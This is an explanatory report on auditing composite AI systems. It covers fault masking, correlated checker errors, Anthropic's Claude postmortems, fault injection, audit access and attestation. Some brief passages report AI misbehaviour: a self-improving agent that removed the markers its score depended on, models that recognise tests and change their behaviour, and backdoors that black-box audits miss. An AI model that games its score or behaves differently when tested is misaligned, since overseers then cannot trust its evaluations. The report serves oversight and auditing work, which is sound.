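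The taxonomy is also hard to use to predict failures. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer* argues that a developer who has only a description of a system's architecture can't use MAST to work out which of the 14 failures to expect. A regulator that had only a diagram of the claims assistant would have the same problem.

### Safe parts and an unsafe whole

Spera (2026) proved in *Safety is Non-Compositional* that two sets of capabilities can each be safe but become unsafe when combined. The smallest example has three capabilities and one rule: a system with both u₁ and u₂ also gains f, which is forbidden. A module with only u₁ or only u₂ can't reach f, but a system that contains both modules can.

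In the claims assistant, u₁ could be the ability to read other people's claims and u₂ the ability to write to applicants. The agency's staff search tool might have u₁, and the letter-writing model might have u₂. If the supplier connects the two, the assistant can reveal one applicant's private information to another.

Spera acknowledges that the mathematics is not new and that security researchers have studied this kind of combination for decades. A provisional patent covers the paper's methods, so Spera has a commercial interest in them. Of 900 records of AI agents using several tools, 42.6% contained a step that needed two or more capabilities at once. This suggests that combinations are common, though most may be harmless.

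The proof shows that safe parts don't guarantee a safe system, so it is also necessary to check what the parts can do together. It doesn't refute assume-guarantee reasoning. Spera's method makes that check quick for somebody who has a complete list of the capabilities and the rules for combining them, but an outside overseer rarely has such a list.

In *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) looked for such failures in AI agents whose harnesses update themselves. They kept the language model fixed and used existing methods to generate updates to the agent's memory, instructions, skills and tools, without trying to make any update harmful. For each pair of updates to different components, they ran the same request in four versions of the harness: the original, one with each update alone, and one with both. They counted a pair as eligible only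 if the first three versions behaved safely and the agent could still do its task with either update alone.

| Test environment | Eligible pairs | Unsafe with both updates | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo (banking tasks) | 157 | 22 | 14.0% |
| Agent-SafetyBench | 11 | 2 | 18.2% |
| Agent Security Bench | 1,243 | 19 | 1.5% |

In one example, an update adds Bob to a group of authorised users, and another adds a bank account to the agent's memory. Members of the group may use the accounts in the memory. Each update is harmless alone, but together they give Bob access to the account.

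Testing every pair would not be enough either. The researchers also found 18 cases in which any two of three updates were safe together but the three together were not. The number of combinations grows quickly. If memory, instructions and tools each have ten possible states, there are 1,300 ways to combine states from at least two of them (3 × 10² + 10³), and one new tool adds another 120.

The rates vary too much between environments to serve as an estimate for commercial products, but they show that ordinary updates can fail together after passing separately. Retesting the complete harness after each update still missed 6 of the 22 failures in the banking tasks, because such a test covers only the combinations that its own tasks activate. A monitor inside the agent, which checked risky combinations just before the agent acted, left two failures.

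Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, reach a similar conclusion from the theory of computation. They show that agents individually proven safe can still behave unsafely as a group, and that no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary agent will ever run a dangerous program. Such a procedure does exist for agents with limited memory and running time, but the problem belongs to a class that computer scientists believe is impractically hard in the worst case, even with a full description of the agent. These results concern methods meant to work for every possible agent, so an engineer may still be able to prove that a particular simple system is safe.

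Arranging modules differently can also make a system safer. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) reports that Rosser and Foerster used an automated search to find arrangements of agents that improved safety by 79.4%. It also reports that Yin and others found that an agent's architecture affected its safety more than the choice of model did. Testing only the model can therefore overstate a product's danger as well as understate it.

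### Claude Code in March and April 2026

Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent, a harness that lets a Claude model read, write and run code. In early March 2026, Anthropic began investigating complaints that Claude Code's answers had got worse. In late April, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes, all outside the model. Customers who called the same models through the API were unaffected.

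| In force | Change | Purpose | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 March to 7 April | Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | Shorter waits, because the screen sometimes seemed frozen | Users found Claude Code less intelligent |
| 26 March to 10 April | Old reasoning deleted when a user returned after more than an hour | Cheaper and faster restarts | A bug repeated the deletion at every later turn, so Claude became forgetful and repetitive |
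| 16 April to 20 April | Instruction to keep text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100 | Less wordy answers from the new Opus 4.7 | Coding quality fell |

Anthropic made the first change deliberately and told users about it in the product. In its tests, the change slightly lowered intelligence and made waits much shorter, and Anthropic thought the tradeoff worthwhile until customers disagreed. Users could restore the old setting, but most kept the default.

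The second change was a real fault, which Anthropic says arose where Claude Code's handling of the conversation, the API and the model's extended reasoning met. It passed several human and automated code reviews, unit tests (which check one piece of code in isolation), end-to-end tests of the whole product, and everyday use by staff. It affected only sessions idle for over an hour, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce inside the company. Finding the cause took more than a week. When Anthropic later had two of its models review the faulty code along with the other code needed to understand it, Opus 4.7 found the bug and Opus 4.6 did not.

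Anthropic had tested the third change internally for several weeks without seeing any sign of harm. During the investigation, it removed lines from the instructions to measure the effect of each, and used a wider set of tests. One of those tests showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

The changes affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a general, irregular decline. At first Anthropic had trouble distinguishing the complaints from normal variation in feedback, and neither its internal use nor its evaluations reproduced the problems.

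An auditor who tested only the models through the API during these weeks would have found no decline. That finding would have been correct, but it would not have applied to Claude Code, which was using the same models with less reasoning effort, with part of their reasoning missing, or with an instruction to be brief.

An auditor who tested only the product could have noticed a decline, depending on the tests. An auditor who began every task in a new session would never have triggered the bug in the second change. The third change had a small effect and lasted only four days. If it lowered the success rate on coding tasks from 80% to 77%, the auditor would have needed to run about 2,900 tasks before the change and another 2,900 after it to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop. An auditor who did detect a decline might well have blamed the model. One who tested on 12 April would have found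 nothing, because Anthropic had already reversed the first two changes and hadn't yet made the third.

Someone with both sets of results could have concluded that the fault was in the harness, because the product had got worse and the models had not. But the results wouldn't have shown which part was responsible.

Anthropic's account concerns code quality rather than safety, but the mechanism is not specific to coding. A similar fault in the claims assistant could make the large model lose its reason for excluding a back-payment halfway through a difficult claim.

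### What module tests are still needed for

Tests of individual modules are still necessary. When the assistant approves the household that earns £600 a week, the regulator can see that the decision is wrong, but the fault could be in a model, the checkers or the router. Someone who runs the small model alone and compares its output with the input the checkers are designed to take can find the weekly figure in minutes. Anthropic used a similar method when it removed lines from its instructions to see what each one did.

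Module tests can also cover situations that rarely occur in the complete system. Suppose the models draft an unlawful letter for one claim in 1,000. To test the filter on 300 unlawful drafts, the regulator would have to submit about 300,000 test claims, which would take more than eight years at 100 a day. The supplier can instead write 300 unlawful letters and give them straight to the filter. If the filter stops them all, the rule of three gives 95% confidence that it misses fewer than 1% of such letters.

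Neumann and Singh therefore want audits of cascades to complement tests of models. In the filter example, calculating the 9.6% requires both measuring the 1% on the filter itself and knowing that the retry unit can submit ten drafts.

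## How does internal fault handling hide problems from outside observers?

Many faults in a composite system never affect its output because another module corrects them first. For example, when a claims assistant handled a cleaner's claim, a retry and a majority vote corrected two internal mistakes, and the regulator saw only the right decision.

### Faults, errors and failures

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) gives the usual definitions of failure, error and fault in dependable computing. A failure occurs when a system's service departs from correct service. An error is a wrong internal state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the cause of an error, and it is dormant until it produces one.

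In the cleaner's claim, the fault was that the small model could not interpret a back-payment. It was dormant while applicants sent ordinary payslips and became active when hers arrived. The empty income field was the error. The retry unit reran the claim on the large model before the error could affect the letter, so there was no failure. The third checker had a separate fault. It counted the back-payment as income, but the other two checkers outvoted it.

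These labels depend on where the observer draws the system's boundary. The empty field is a failure to somebody testing the small model alone, but an internal error in the assistant as a whole.

Fault masking is internal handling that stops a fault from becoming a visible failure. Avižienis and colleagues use the term more narrowly, for redundancy, such as voting, that operates on every request whether or not anything has gone wrong.

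### How AI systems absorb faults

The simplest method is to retry a step when a check finds an error. This works well for intermittent faults, such as a dropped connection or an unlucky choice of words by a language model, but not for faults that occur every time. If the small model can't interpret back-payments at all, running it again will probably produce another empty field.

Falling back to another model, as Microsoft's router does, deals with some of these recurring faults because the other model may not share them. The user still gets an answer, though it may be worse if the substitute is weaker.

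A system can handle errors by majority vote, without a check to find them. It runs several modules on every request and takes the most common answer. The votes can also come from repeated answers by one model. According to *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025), Wang and others used this method to raise a model's accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems by 17.9 percentage points, with no further training.

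In self-correction, a model detects and revises a mistake in its own work, either while it reasons or in a second pass. A user who reads only the final answer can't tell whether the model corrected a mistake along the way.

Self-repair goes further, because the system changes itself to prevent the error from returning. The claims assistant's note about back-payments was a repair of this kind. Unlike a technician's repair, it can happen without anyone at the supplier learning of the fault. The small model still can't interpret back-payments, and the errors will return if somebody clears the memory.

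Users want a system to mask its faults. The cleaner needed a correct decision, and a system that reported every internal fault to her instead of fixing it would have served her worse. But each masked fault is evidence about the system's condition that an outside observer never receives.

### Three checkers and a vote

The assistant's three checkers show how much information a vote can hide. Suppose each checker is right on 99% of claims and their mistakes are independent. The assistant approves a claim if at least two checkers vote "eligible" and otherwise refuses it. For an applicant who really is eligible, the chance that at least one checker errs is

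1 − 0.99³ ≈ 3.0%

The assistant wrongly refuses the claim only if two or three checkers err:

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.03%

The vote therefore hides about 99 of every 100 claims on which a checker makes a mistake.

Now suppose one checker silently stops. It casts no vote, but the assistant still requires two votes to approve a claim, so both of the remaining checkers must be right. The chance of a wrongful refusal becomes

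1 − 0.99² ≈ 2.0%

which is about 67 times as high. Among 100,000 eligible applicants, wrongful refusals would rise from about 30 to about 1,990.

The regulator would have had almost no warning. If it had submitted 3,000 claims for eligible applicants before the checker stopped, it could have expected 0.9 wrongful refusals, with a 41% chance of seeing none. Yet a checker would have erred on about 89 of those claims. After the checker stopped, a regulator submitting 100 claims a day would see about two wrongful refusals daily and would soon notice, but by then the assistant would be wrongly refusing eligible real applicants at the same rate.

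A regulator that looked only for wrongful approvals would see an improvement. The system now approves an ineligible applicant only if both remaining checkers are wrong, which lowers the chance of a wrongful approval from 0.03% to 0.01%.

Extra redundancy makes the system safer and can hide its decline for longer. Suppose the supplier installs five such checkers and requires three votes for approval:

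| Checkers still working | Wrongful refusals | Expected number in 3,000 test claims |
|---|---|---|
| Five | 0.001% | 0.03 |
| Four | 0.06% | 1.8 |
| Three | 3.0% | 89 |

Losing the first checker multiplies the failure rate by 60, yet the regulator still has a 17% chance of seeing no failure in a month of tests. Losing a second checker then causes a sudden breakdown. Avižienis and colleagues warn that masking faults can conceal an "eventually fatal loss of protective redundancy", which is why, they note, practical systems generally combine masking with error detection.

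### Do the checkers really fail independently?

The 0.03% figure depends on the assumption that the checkers' mistakes are unrelated. Software engineers made the same assumption in N-version programming, in which separate teams each write a program from the same specification and the system uses the output that most of the programs agree on.

Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986) reports a 1984 test of the assumption that separately written versions of a program fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Each version had to pass 200 acceptance tests before the researchers ran it on a million random cases. Six versions never failed, and the least reliable was right more than 99% of the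 time.

However, at least two versions failed together in 1,255 cases, whereas independent failures at the observed rates would have produced about 126. In two cases, eight of the 27 versions failed at once.

Some of the shared mistakes came from difficult points in the problem. To check whether three points lie on a straight line, a program can measure the angle they form, which is 0 or 180 degrees if they do. More than one programmer forgot the 180-degree case. This mistake made one version fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first version failed every time the second did. The common faults found in the preliminary analysis all involved versions from both universities, so shared teaching at one of them doesn't explain the result.

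Knight and Leveson cautioned that their finding, that separately written programs fail together more often than independence predicts, might not extend to other programs, and that voting might still be worthwhile. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026), a recent replication, supports the finding and also suggests that voting is worthwhile. The researchers gave the same specification to AI coding agents and tested the 48 programs that passed the acceptance tests. They found 429 joint failures, compared with the 115 expected if the programs failed independently. Voting among three programs still reduced the average number of failures in a million cases from 387 to 131, and 11,844 of the 17,296 possible trios had no failures.

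Even so, the remaining 131 failures are far more than we would expect if the programs failed independently. The 48 programs form 1,128 pairs, so the 115 predicted joint failures average about 0.1 per pair. A trio contains three pairs, so it should have averaged about 0.3 failures.

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) tested voting among LLM-generated programs, using twelve models and 224 programming problems, in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*. Voting among five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which was 44% of the gain expected if the programs had failed independently. The share fell below 30% when all the programs came from one model. Mixing models helped much more than changing the programming language or the prompt.

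The pattern also appears outside code. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested models on multiple-choice legal questions and found that those that answered incorrectly picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, less than the best single model's 90.5%, although 98.4% of the questions were answered correctly by at least one model. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that shared errors are more common among models from the same developer and among more accurate models. If that continues, using better models for all three checkers will make each one more reliable but may also make their remaining mistakes more alike.

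A formula in *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) shows how little extra voters then contribute. If ρ is the correlation between two voters, from 0 for independent voters to 1 for identical ones, then N voters are worth

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, three checkers are worth 1.5 and fifteen are worth about 1.9. No number of them is worth more than two.

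Voting can work well despite correlation when there are many possible wrong answers. If the wrong answers scatter, the right one can win with less than half of the votes. The claims assistant doesn't have this advantage, because its checkers vote only "eligible" or "not eligible", so any two that err on the same claim will agree.

Suppose all three checkers misread an unusual kind of income that 0.5% of eligible applicants have, and each checker also errs independently on about 0.5% of the other claims. Each checker is still right 99% of the time, so separate reports on them would look the same as before. But the assistant now wrongly refuses 0.51% of eligible applicants, 17 times the rate if all the checkers' mistakes were independent. The votes would also look more reassuring, because the checkers now disagree on 1.5% of claims instead of 3%.

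An overseer can't safely assume that components fail independently just because tests haven't contradicted it. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment could justify this assumption at the very low failure rates required of life-critical software.

### Claude in August and September 2025

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes in detail three separate faults in the computing infrastructure that runs Claude, a commercial AI service. The service partly absorbed the faults, but they intermittently lowered the quality of Claude's answers. Users began to complain in early August, but Anthropic did not open an investigation until late in the month.

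On 5 August, some requests to the Sonnet 4 model began going to the wrong servers, which were set up for a coming version that could read up to a million tokens at once. At first, this affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, engineers made a routine change to load balancing, which distributes requests among servers, and the share began to climb. It peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August.

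About 30% of Claude Code users in this period had at least one message routed to the wrong kind of server. The routing was "sticky", meaning that once a wrong server had answered a request, it was likely to answer the follow-up messages too. Some users therefore had a run of poor answers while others noticed nothing.

An outside tester's chance of reaching a wrong server depended on when and where it tested. When 0.8% of requests were misrouted, a tester would have needed 373 independent requests for a 95% chance of at least one being misrouted. Messages in the same conversation would not have counted as independent, because sticky routing tended to send them to the same server. Through Google's cloud, less than 0.0004% of requests to Claude were misrouted, so a tester there would have needed at least about 750,000 independent requests for the same chance.

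A second fault, introduced on 25 August, was easier to see. A misconfiguration on servers with Google's TPU chips occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should rarely appear, so Thai or Chinese characters turned up in answers to English questions. Anthropic reversed the change on 2 September.

The history of the third fault began in December 2024, when engineers found that the TPU servers sometimes dropped the most probable next token at temperature zero. They added a workaround and later traced the problem to a mismatch in numerical precision between steps of the calculation. In late August 2025, they corrected the mismatch and removed the workaround, which no longer seemed necessary.

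However, the workaround had also hidden a deeper fault in the compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for the chips. A fast method of finding the most probable tokens sometimes returned completely wrong results, but only for certain model configurations and numbers of requests processed together. After the engineers removed the workaround, the fault affected Claude Haiku 3.5 and possibly some requests to Sonnet 4 and Opus 3. It was very hard to study because it appeared or disappeared depending on unrelated conditions, such as whether debugging tools were switched on.

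Anthropic's evaluations did not capture the decline that users reported, in part because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. This recovery helped users through many of the errors, but it also made the tests less sensitive to them, because an evaluation that scores only the final result gives full marks to a model that makes an error and then corrects it.

Privacy rules also slowed the inquiry. Anthropic restricts when its engineers can read conversations, especially those that users have not submitted as feedback, so the engineers often could not examine the ones they needed to reproduce the faults. The complaints were confusing because each fault had different symptoms on different platforms. When complaints rose sharply on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with the load-balancing change made that day.

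Anthropic promised more sensitive evaluations, continuous testing of the live service, and better tools for investigating user reports while preserving privacy. These measures did not prevent the April 2026 case, in which users again complained about Claude Code before the company's tests showed any sign of a problem. Both accounts come from Anthropic, and no outside body has published a check of either.

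### What the supplier should report

A system can mask a fault and still report it. Some safety-critical systems do not mask disagreements at all. Knight and Leveson describe the flap controls of the Airbus A310, which ran two different programs and disconnected when the programs' outputs differed by more than a set amount, so that the aircraft had to land using backup procedures. A Swedish railway system turned its signals red when its two programs disagreed.

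The claims assistant could likewise use two checkers and send every disagreement to the agency's staff. If each checker errs independently on 1% of claims, they will disagree on about 4,000 of the agency's 200,000 claims a year and both be wrong on about 20. The agency could instead keep the three-way vote, which takes less staff time, and tell the regulator how often the vote is split.

Counts of retries, fallbacks and split votes are useful because these events are much more common than failures. To detect a doubling in wrong decisions from 0.1% to 0.2%, the regulator needed about 23,500 test claims before the change and as many after it. If the retry unit normally repeats 5% of claims and that rate doubles to 10%, the same statistical test requires only about 435 claims before the change and 435 after. At 100 test claims a day, that shortens the wait after the change from 235 days to less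 than five.

The supplier should also report how much redundancy remains. In the example of the stopped checker, a record of how many checkers voted on each claim would have shown that one was missing from the first claim after it stopped. A regulator that counted only failures would have had to wait for applicants to suffer them.

Near misses, where only the last defence prevented a failure, should be counted separately. One example is a letter containing another applicant's data that the output filter held back. When the retry unit submits ten such drafts for a single claim, a count of near misses would reveal the danger even if the filter stopped all ten.

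The format of the report limits what it can convey. One of Beer's principles of organisation is that whatever converts information as it crosses a boundary must be able to distinguish as many states as the channel that carries it. Each of the assistant's nine modules can be working or not, which gives 2⁹ = 512 combinations. A single green, amber or red status has only three possible values, while a list of nine entries can distinguish all 512 combinations.

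Urgent problems need a faster reporting route than a monthly table. Beer used the term "algedonic signals", from the Greek words for pain and pleasure, for alarms that bypass an organisation's normal reporting. *Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Khan, 2026) applies the idea to AI companies and interprets incident reports and emergency shutdown switches as attempts to build such channels. Fletcher and Khan also take a warning from Beer that systems often fail because somebody filters out the danger signals or treats them as an administrative nuisance, rather than for lack of data.

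For the claims assistant, an algedonic signal could be an automatic message to the regulator whenever fewer than three checkers vote or the filter stops working. The message should not need approval from the supplier's managers, who might prefer to fix the problem before reporting it.

*Expansion of situations theory for exploring shared awareness in human-intelligent autonomous systems* (2024) argues that an autonomous system can't have true algedonic (pain and pleasure) feedback because, unlike a person, it faces no risk to its own existence. That difference may matter for a soldier working alongside a machine, but an alarm to a regulator needs only a reliable trigger and someone who will act on it.

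### Causing faults on purpose

Waiting for real faults is a slow way to test fault handling. In fault injection, testers deliberately introduce faults or errors and observe how the system responds. Avižienis and colleagues list it among the methods for checking fault-tolerance mechanisms. The quantity to measure is coverage, the probability that the mechanism handles a fault, given that one has occurred.

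For the claims assistant, the supplier could run the following tests on a copy of the system while the regulator watches:

- switch off one checker
- make the large model unavailable
- enter a weekly income where the checkers expect a monthly one
- give all three checkers the same wrong income limit

For each test, the regulator would record whether the decision was still right, whether the assistant counted the event in its report, and whether it sent an alarm when it should have. A wrong decision is better with an alarm than without one. A right decision with no record shows that the assistant masks that fault completely.

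If the supplier injects 300 independent faults of one type and the assistant handles them all, the rule of three gives 95% confidence that coverage for that type is above 99%.

A fault-injection result applies only to the faults that somebody thought to inject. Avižienis and colleagues distinguish mistakes in the handling mechanism from wrong assumptions about which faults will occur. A supplier that always simulates a broken model by leaving a field empty can test the retry unit thoroughly without learning what happens when a model fills the field with a confident guess. Giving all the checkers the same wrong limit tests the assumption that they fail independently, which switching off one checker does not.

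Testers must also decide where to inject the faults. Using a separate copy of the assistant protects applicants, but the copy may not match the configuration the public uses. Injecting faults into the live service avoids this problem but could lead to wrongful refusals, so the supplier would have to hold back the affected letters and decide those claims again.

### Too many reports, or misleading ones

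An overseer can receive too many reports of faults that the system has already handled. With independent checkers, the assistant would have a split vote on about 6,000 claims a year, or 16 a day. If each split vote triggered an alert, the regulator's staff would soon stop reading them. *Interactive Execution Monitoring of Agent Teams* (2011) cites a study of a children's intensive care unit in which 86% of alarms were false. The paper's own system, which monitored battlefield scenarios for threats, gave each alert one of four priorities. The researchers and their military experts judged fewer than 10% of the alerts too minor to send, and none of the highest-priority ones.

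Sorting reports by urgency answers much of this objection. Split votes can go into a monthly table, where 16 a day is normal and a rise to 40 should be explained, while the loss of a checker triggers an immediate message. *Doberman* (2026), a control system for physics experiments, also raises an alarm's level if nobody clears it after repeated messages, and it can alert experts instead of the staff on routine duty. It can silence alarms automatically for a set period, which prevents floods but needs a limit because silencing an alarm can also hide a fault.

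Gaming of the reported numbers is harder to prevent. A supplier that wants fewer retries in its report can improve the small model, but it can also make the retry unit less sensitive, so that doubtful results pass without a retry. Both changes lower the reported number, but the second causes more applicants to receive wrong decisions. A supplier could also replace the three checkers with copies of one model, which would remove almost all split votes and most of the protection that voting gives. An automatic process that adjusts the system to improve its reported numbers could find the same kind of shortcut without anyone intending it, as the Darwin Gödel Machine did when it removed the markers that its score depended on.

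How a regulator uses the counts affects how strong this temptation is. If it fines suppliers for a high retry rate, it gives them a reason to stop retrying. It would do better to treat a sudden change in either direction as a reason to ask questions, and to reserve penalties for wrong decisions and false reports.

The regulator can also compare the reports with evidence that the supplier does not control. If retries fall by half while wrongful refusals among the regulator's own test claims rise, the retry unit has probably become less sensitive. Fault injection can test the reporting itself and can reveal a broken counter. For example, the regulator could have an independent engineer blank 50 income fields on random days without telling the staff who compile the report. If the month's retry total doesn't include those 50, the regulator has reason to doubt the other numbers as well.

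## What access would show auditors what the outputs do not?

The regulator sees counts of retries and split votes only after the supplier has compiled them. An auditor with access to the system itself could check those counts and investigate things they don't cover, such as which module made a particular mistake.

### The case against black-box audits

Casper and colleagues argue that auditors with only black-box access will miss some faults and misjudge others. Auditors can't test every input an AI system accepts, so they have to guess which ones matter, and they tend to miss rare failures such as backdoors (hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers). A developer who knows the test questions can correct the answers to those questions without fixing the underlying fault. Asking the system to explain itself helps little, because a language model's stated reasons often differ from the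 process that produced its answer.

For a composite system, the most important objection in "Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits" is that such access prevents auditors from studying components separately. Engineers routinely take a system apart to find a fault. An auditor with black-box access can't test an output filter on its own, and may not know that the system has one.

Later evidence supports this objection. When Claude Code got worse in the spring of 2026, tests of the finished product could have shown the decline but not which part was responsible. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analysed 184 failures of multi-agent systems, using logs that contained what each agent wrote but not what it had been given to read. In at least 21% of cases, a developer could not reliably work out from the log which agent was at fault. An overseer with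 black-box access has even less information, because it sees only the final answer.

The objection about known test questions now applies to models as well as developers. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026), a study by the UK's AISI, warns that a model may recognise a test and change its behaviour, and that this already threatens the validity of some audits.

A regulator that has found a wrong decision also needs to know its cause, and source code can help with that. While lobbying the European Union in 2021, Google claimed that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to its source code, such as testing inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated. It has some merit for performance alone, and Cen and Alur's case for black-box audits rests on similar grounds.

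### What each kind of access adds

Suppose an audit of the claims assistant finds the household that earns £600 a week and was wrongly approved. A trace of the claim would show that the small model entered 600 as the income and that all three checkers compared this with the monthly limit of £1,900. The auditor could then run the small model by itself on other weekly payslips to see whether it always copies the weekly figure. A configuration history, a dated record of every change, would show when the supplier installed that model and therefore which past decisions need review.

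The history also tells the regulator which of its own test results still describe the present configuration.

Fault logs contain the individual entries behind the supplier's monthly counts, so an auditor can recount them. The auditor can also use a replica, a separate copy of the system, to inject faults or rerun a claim with one detail altered.

Source code is most useful for the untrained parts of a system, such as the rules that connect the modules. Opening a six-press combination lock by trial and error can take a million attempts, but a programmer who reads its code may find the combination in minutes. An auditor could search the claims assistant's code for counters, or for a rule that treats the regulator's test account differently. The code is little help in predicting how a language model will interpret a payslip, because that depends on the model's training.

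Auditors with access to a trained module's weights can calculate which changes to an input would most push it towards a wrong answer, instead of searching by trial and error. They can train it a little further to see whether it still has harmful abilities that its developer tried to remove. They can also study its activations. Casper and colleagues give the example of an auditor checking whether a chatbot panders to its users' politics. With black-box tests, the auditor can only collect conversations in which the chatbot doesn't seem to pander. The auditor would have stronger evidence that it doesn't if a classifier could not tell from the model's activations whether the user had claimed to be conservative or liberal.

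*A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that a model's activations can contain information that its answers leave out. The researchers gave small open models transcripts in which AI agents had failed at a task, and asked which step caused the failure. On short transcripts, a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters named the right step 14.3% of the time with the best of three prompting methods. A linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's activations, found the right step 47.6% of the time. The probe needed labelled examples, and the researchers did not probe any larger model.

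According to Taylor and colleagues, developers are starting to use simple probes in some products, but more advanced methods of this kind are not yet mature enough for broad use where safety is critical. Access to weights allows more kinds of test, as Casper and colleagues argued, but those tests can't yet guarantee that a model is safe.

Overseers need different access for different questions:

| Overseer's question | Least access that answers it |
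|---|---|
| How often does the assistant refuse eligible applicants? | Black-box access, with test claims whose right answers are known |
| When did the configuration change? | Configuration history |
| Which configuration decided this claim? | Trace that names the configuration, or attestation if the supplier's word is not enough |
| Which module caused this wrong decision? | Full trace, and often a replica to confirm the answer |
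| How many faults does the system correct unseen? | Fault logs |
| What would happen if a checker stopped? | Replica with fault injection |
| Does any rule single out the regulator's test claims? | Source code |
| Does a model have harmful abilities that ordinary tests don't reveal? | Weights, with permission to train a copy further |
| Did the supplier take reasonable care? | Documents, internal test results and interviews with staff |

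Auditors can answer most of these questions without the weights. In practice, their access tends to depend on who they are. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) lists the typical arrangements. A company's own teams have white-box access, trusted outside auditors have grey-box access, and regulators have one or the other. Independent researchers and users have only black-box access, although users may encounter behaviour that controlled tests never produce.

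### Looking inside from time to time

Inspecting a system constantly would be expensive and could draw the regulator into running it. In Beer's model of an organisation, the part that manages current operations, called System Three, instead has an extra channel, Three Star (3*), for occasionally looking at those operations directly. Beer described these interventions as "sporadic" and "high-variety" (they take in far more detail than routine reports), and gave audit as a typical example.

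Beer still treated each division of a company as a black box for the corporation's managers, who were supposed to manage the division as a whole and let it run its own internal affairs. Similarly, a regulator could inspect the claims assistant in detail a few times a year and leave the supplier to run it.

Even a small sample of traces can reveal checker errors that the decision letters would probably not show. Suppose the regulator picks 100 past claims from eligible applicants at random and reads the full traces. If each checker errs independently on 1% of claims, there is a 95% chance that at least one trace contains a split vote, but only a 3% chance that the 100 letters include a wrongful refusal.

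Sporadic visits can miss a temporary problem. If a dangerous configuration ran for two weeks of the year, four visits on random days would have about a 14% chance of overlapping with it. The supplier therefore has to keep traces and configuration histories between visits, so that an inspector can choose any past date. Choosing the dates afterwards also makes it harder for the supplier to prepare for an inspection.

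*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) lists schedules for a company's own auditors, from annual to continuous, along with ad hoc reviews. An ad hoc review of the claims assistant after a new model arrives, or after retries suddenly double, would be close to what Beer had in mind.

### Recording the structure

To examine a system as it was on a past date, an inspector needs a record of how it was put together then. Software engineers have long kept such records for ordinary programs. *Agentic Configuration Management (ACM)* (2026), by Quessadda-Vial of the accounting and consulting firm PwC, adapts the practice to systems of AI agents.

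In ACM, every model, prompt, tool, agent and policy is a separate configuration item. Nobody can edit a recorded version, so any change creates a new one. Links record which items depend on which. A baseline fixes a complete set of versions, so "the configuration of 1 March" refers to one definite arrangement.

The links show what a change might affect. If the supplier replaces the small model, ACM assigns the change a level of impact and passes it along the links to the checkers, which read the model's output, and then to whatever depends on them. Quessadda-Vial proves that this process always stops and gives the same result, because the number of levels is finite and an item's level can only rise. With nine modules and four levels, for example, at most 27 increases are possible (9 × 3).

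ACM could help a regulator decide which findings to recheck after a change. But it can follow only recorded links, and few developers would have recorded one between SE-Agent's programming notes and its refusals.

Quessadda-Vial also compared five platforms for managing AI applications. All five keep versions of prompts and record traces, but she found none that offers a fixed baseline of the whole configuration or a map of its dependencies. The comparison is not independent, because she developed an alternative, but an inspector would need the features she found missing.

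ACM separates the configuration, which is what the supplier intends to run, from the runtime, which is one execution of it. The claims assistant's memory does not fit neatly into either, because the assistant writes notes at runtime that then change the routing. Unless the supplier records each note as a new version, the configuration record will not include these structural changes.

### Attestation

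A configuration record shows what the supplier says it was running. To check this, the regulator could use attestation, which for the claims assistant could work as follows:

1. The regulator audits a configuration and stores its hash, a short number calculated from the contents of all its files. Changing a single character in any file gives a different hash.
2. When the assistant starts, secure hardware calculates the hash of the files it loads.
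3. The regulator submits a claim with a random number that it has never used before.
4. The assistant writes its letter. The hardware then produces a statement containing the configuration's hash, the random number and a hash of the letter, and signs it with a secret key protected inside the chip.
5. The regulator uses the chip maker's public certificate to check the signature. It also checks that the random number and the letter are the right ones, and compares the configuration's hash with the one from its audit.

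If everything matches, the regulator has strong evidence that the audited configuration produced this letter. The random number prevents the supplier from reusing an old statement. The regulator can make these checks without a copy of the weights, but it has to trust the chip maker and the security of the key.

The evidence that the configuration is safe has to come from the audit, because attestation doesn't provide it. The version of the assistant that approved the household earning £600 a week would pass every attestation check, because the hash would match whether or not the checkers converted weekly income to monthly.

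Attestation is harder for a composite system. If another company hosts the large model, the supplier's hardware can't attest it, and that company has to provide its own attestation. If the hash covers the notes in the assistant's memory, it changes every time the assistant writes one, but leaving them out would let a note alter the routing without changing the hash. The supplier could attest the fixed modules and keep a separate log of the notes.

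The supplier could also run the audited configuration on the regulator's test claims and a different one on real applicants' claims. To rule this out, the regulator would need signed statements for both kinds of claim.

### Can anyone identify the module at fault?

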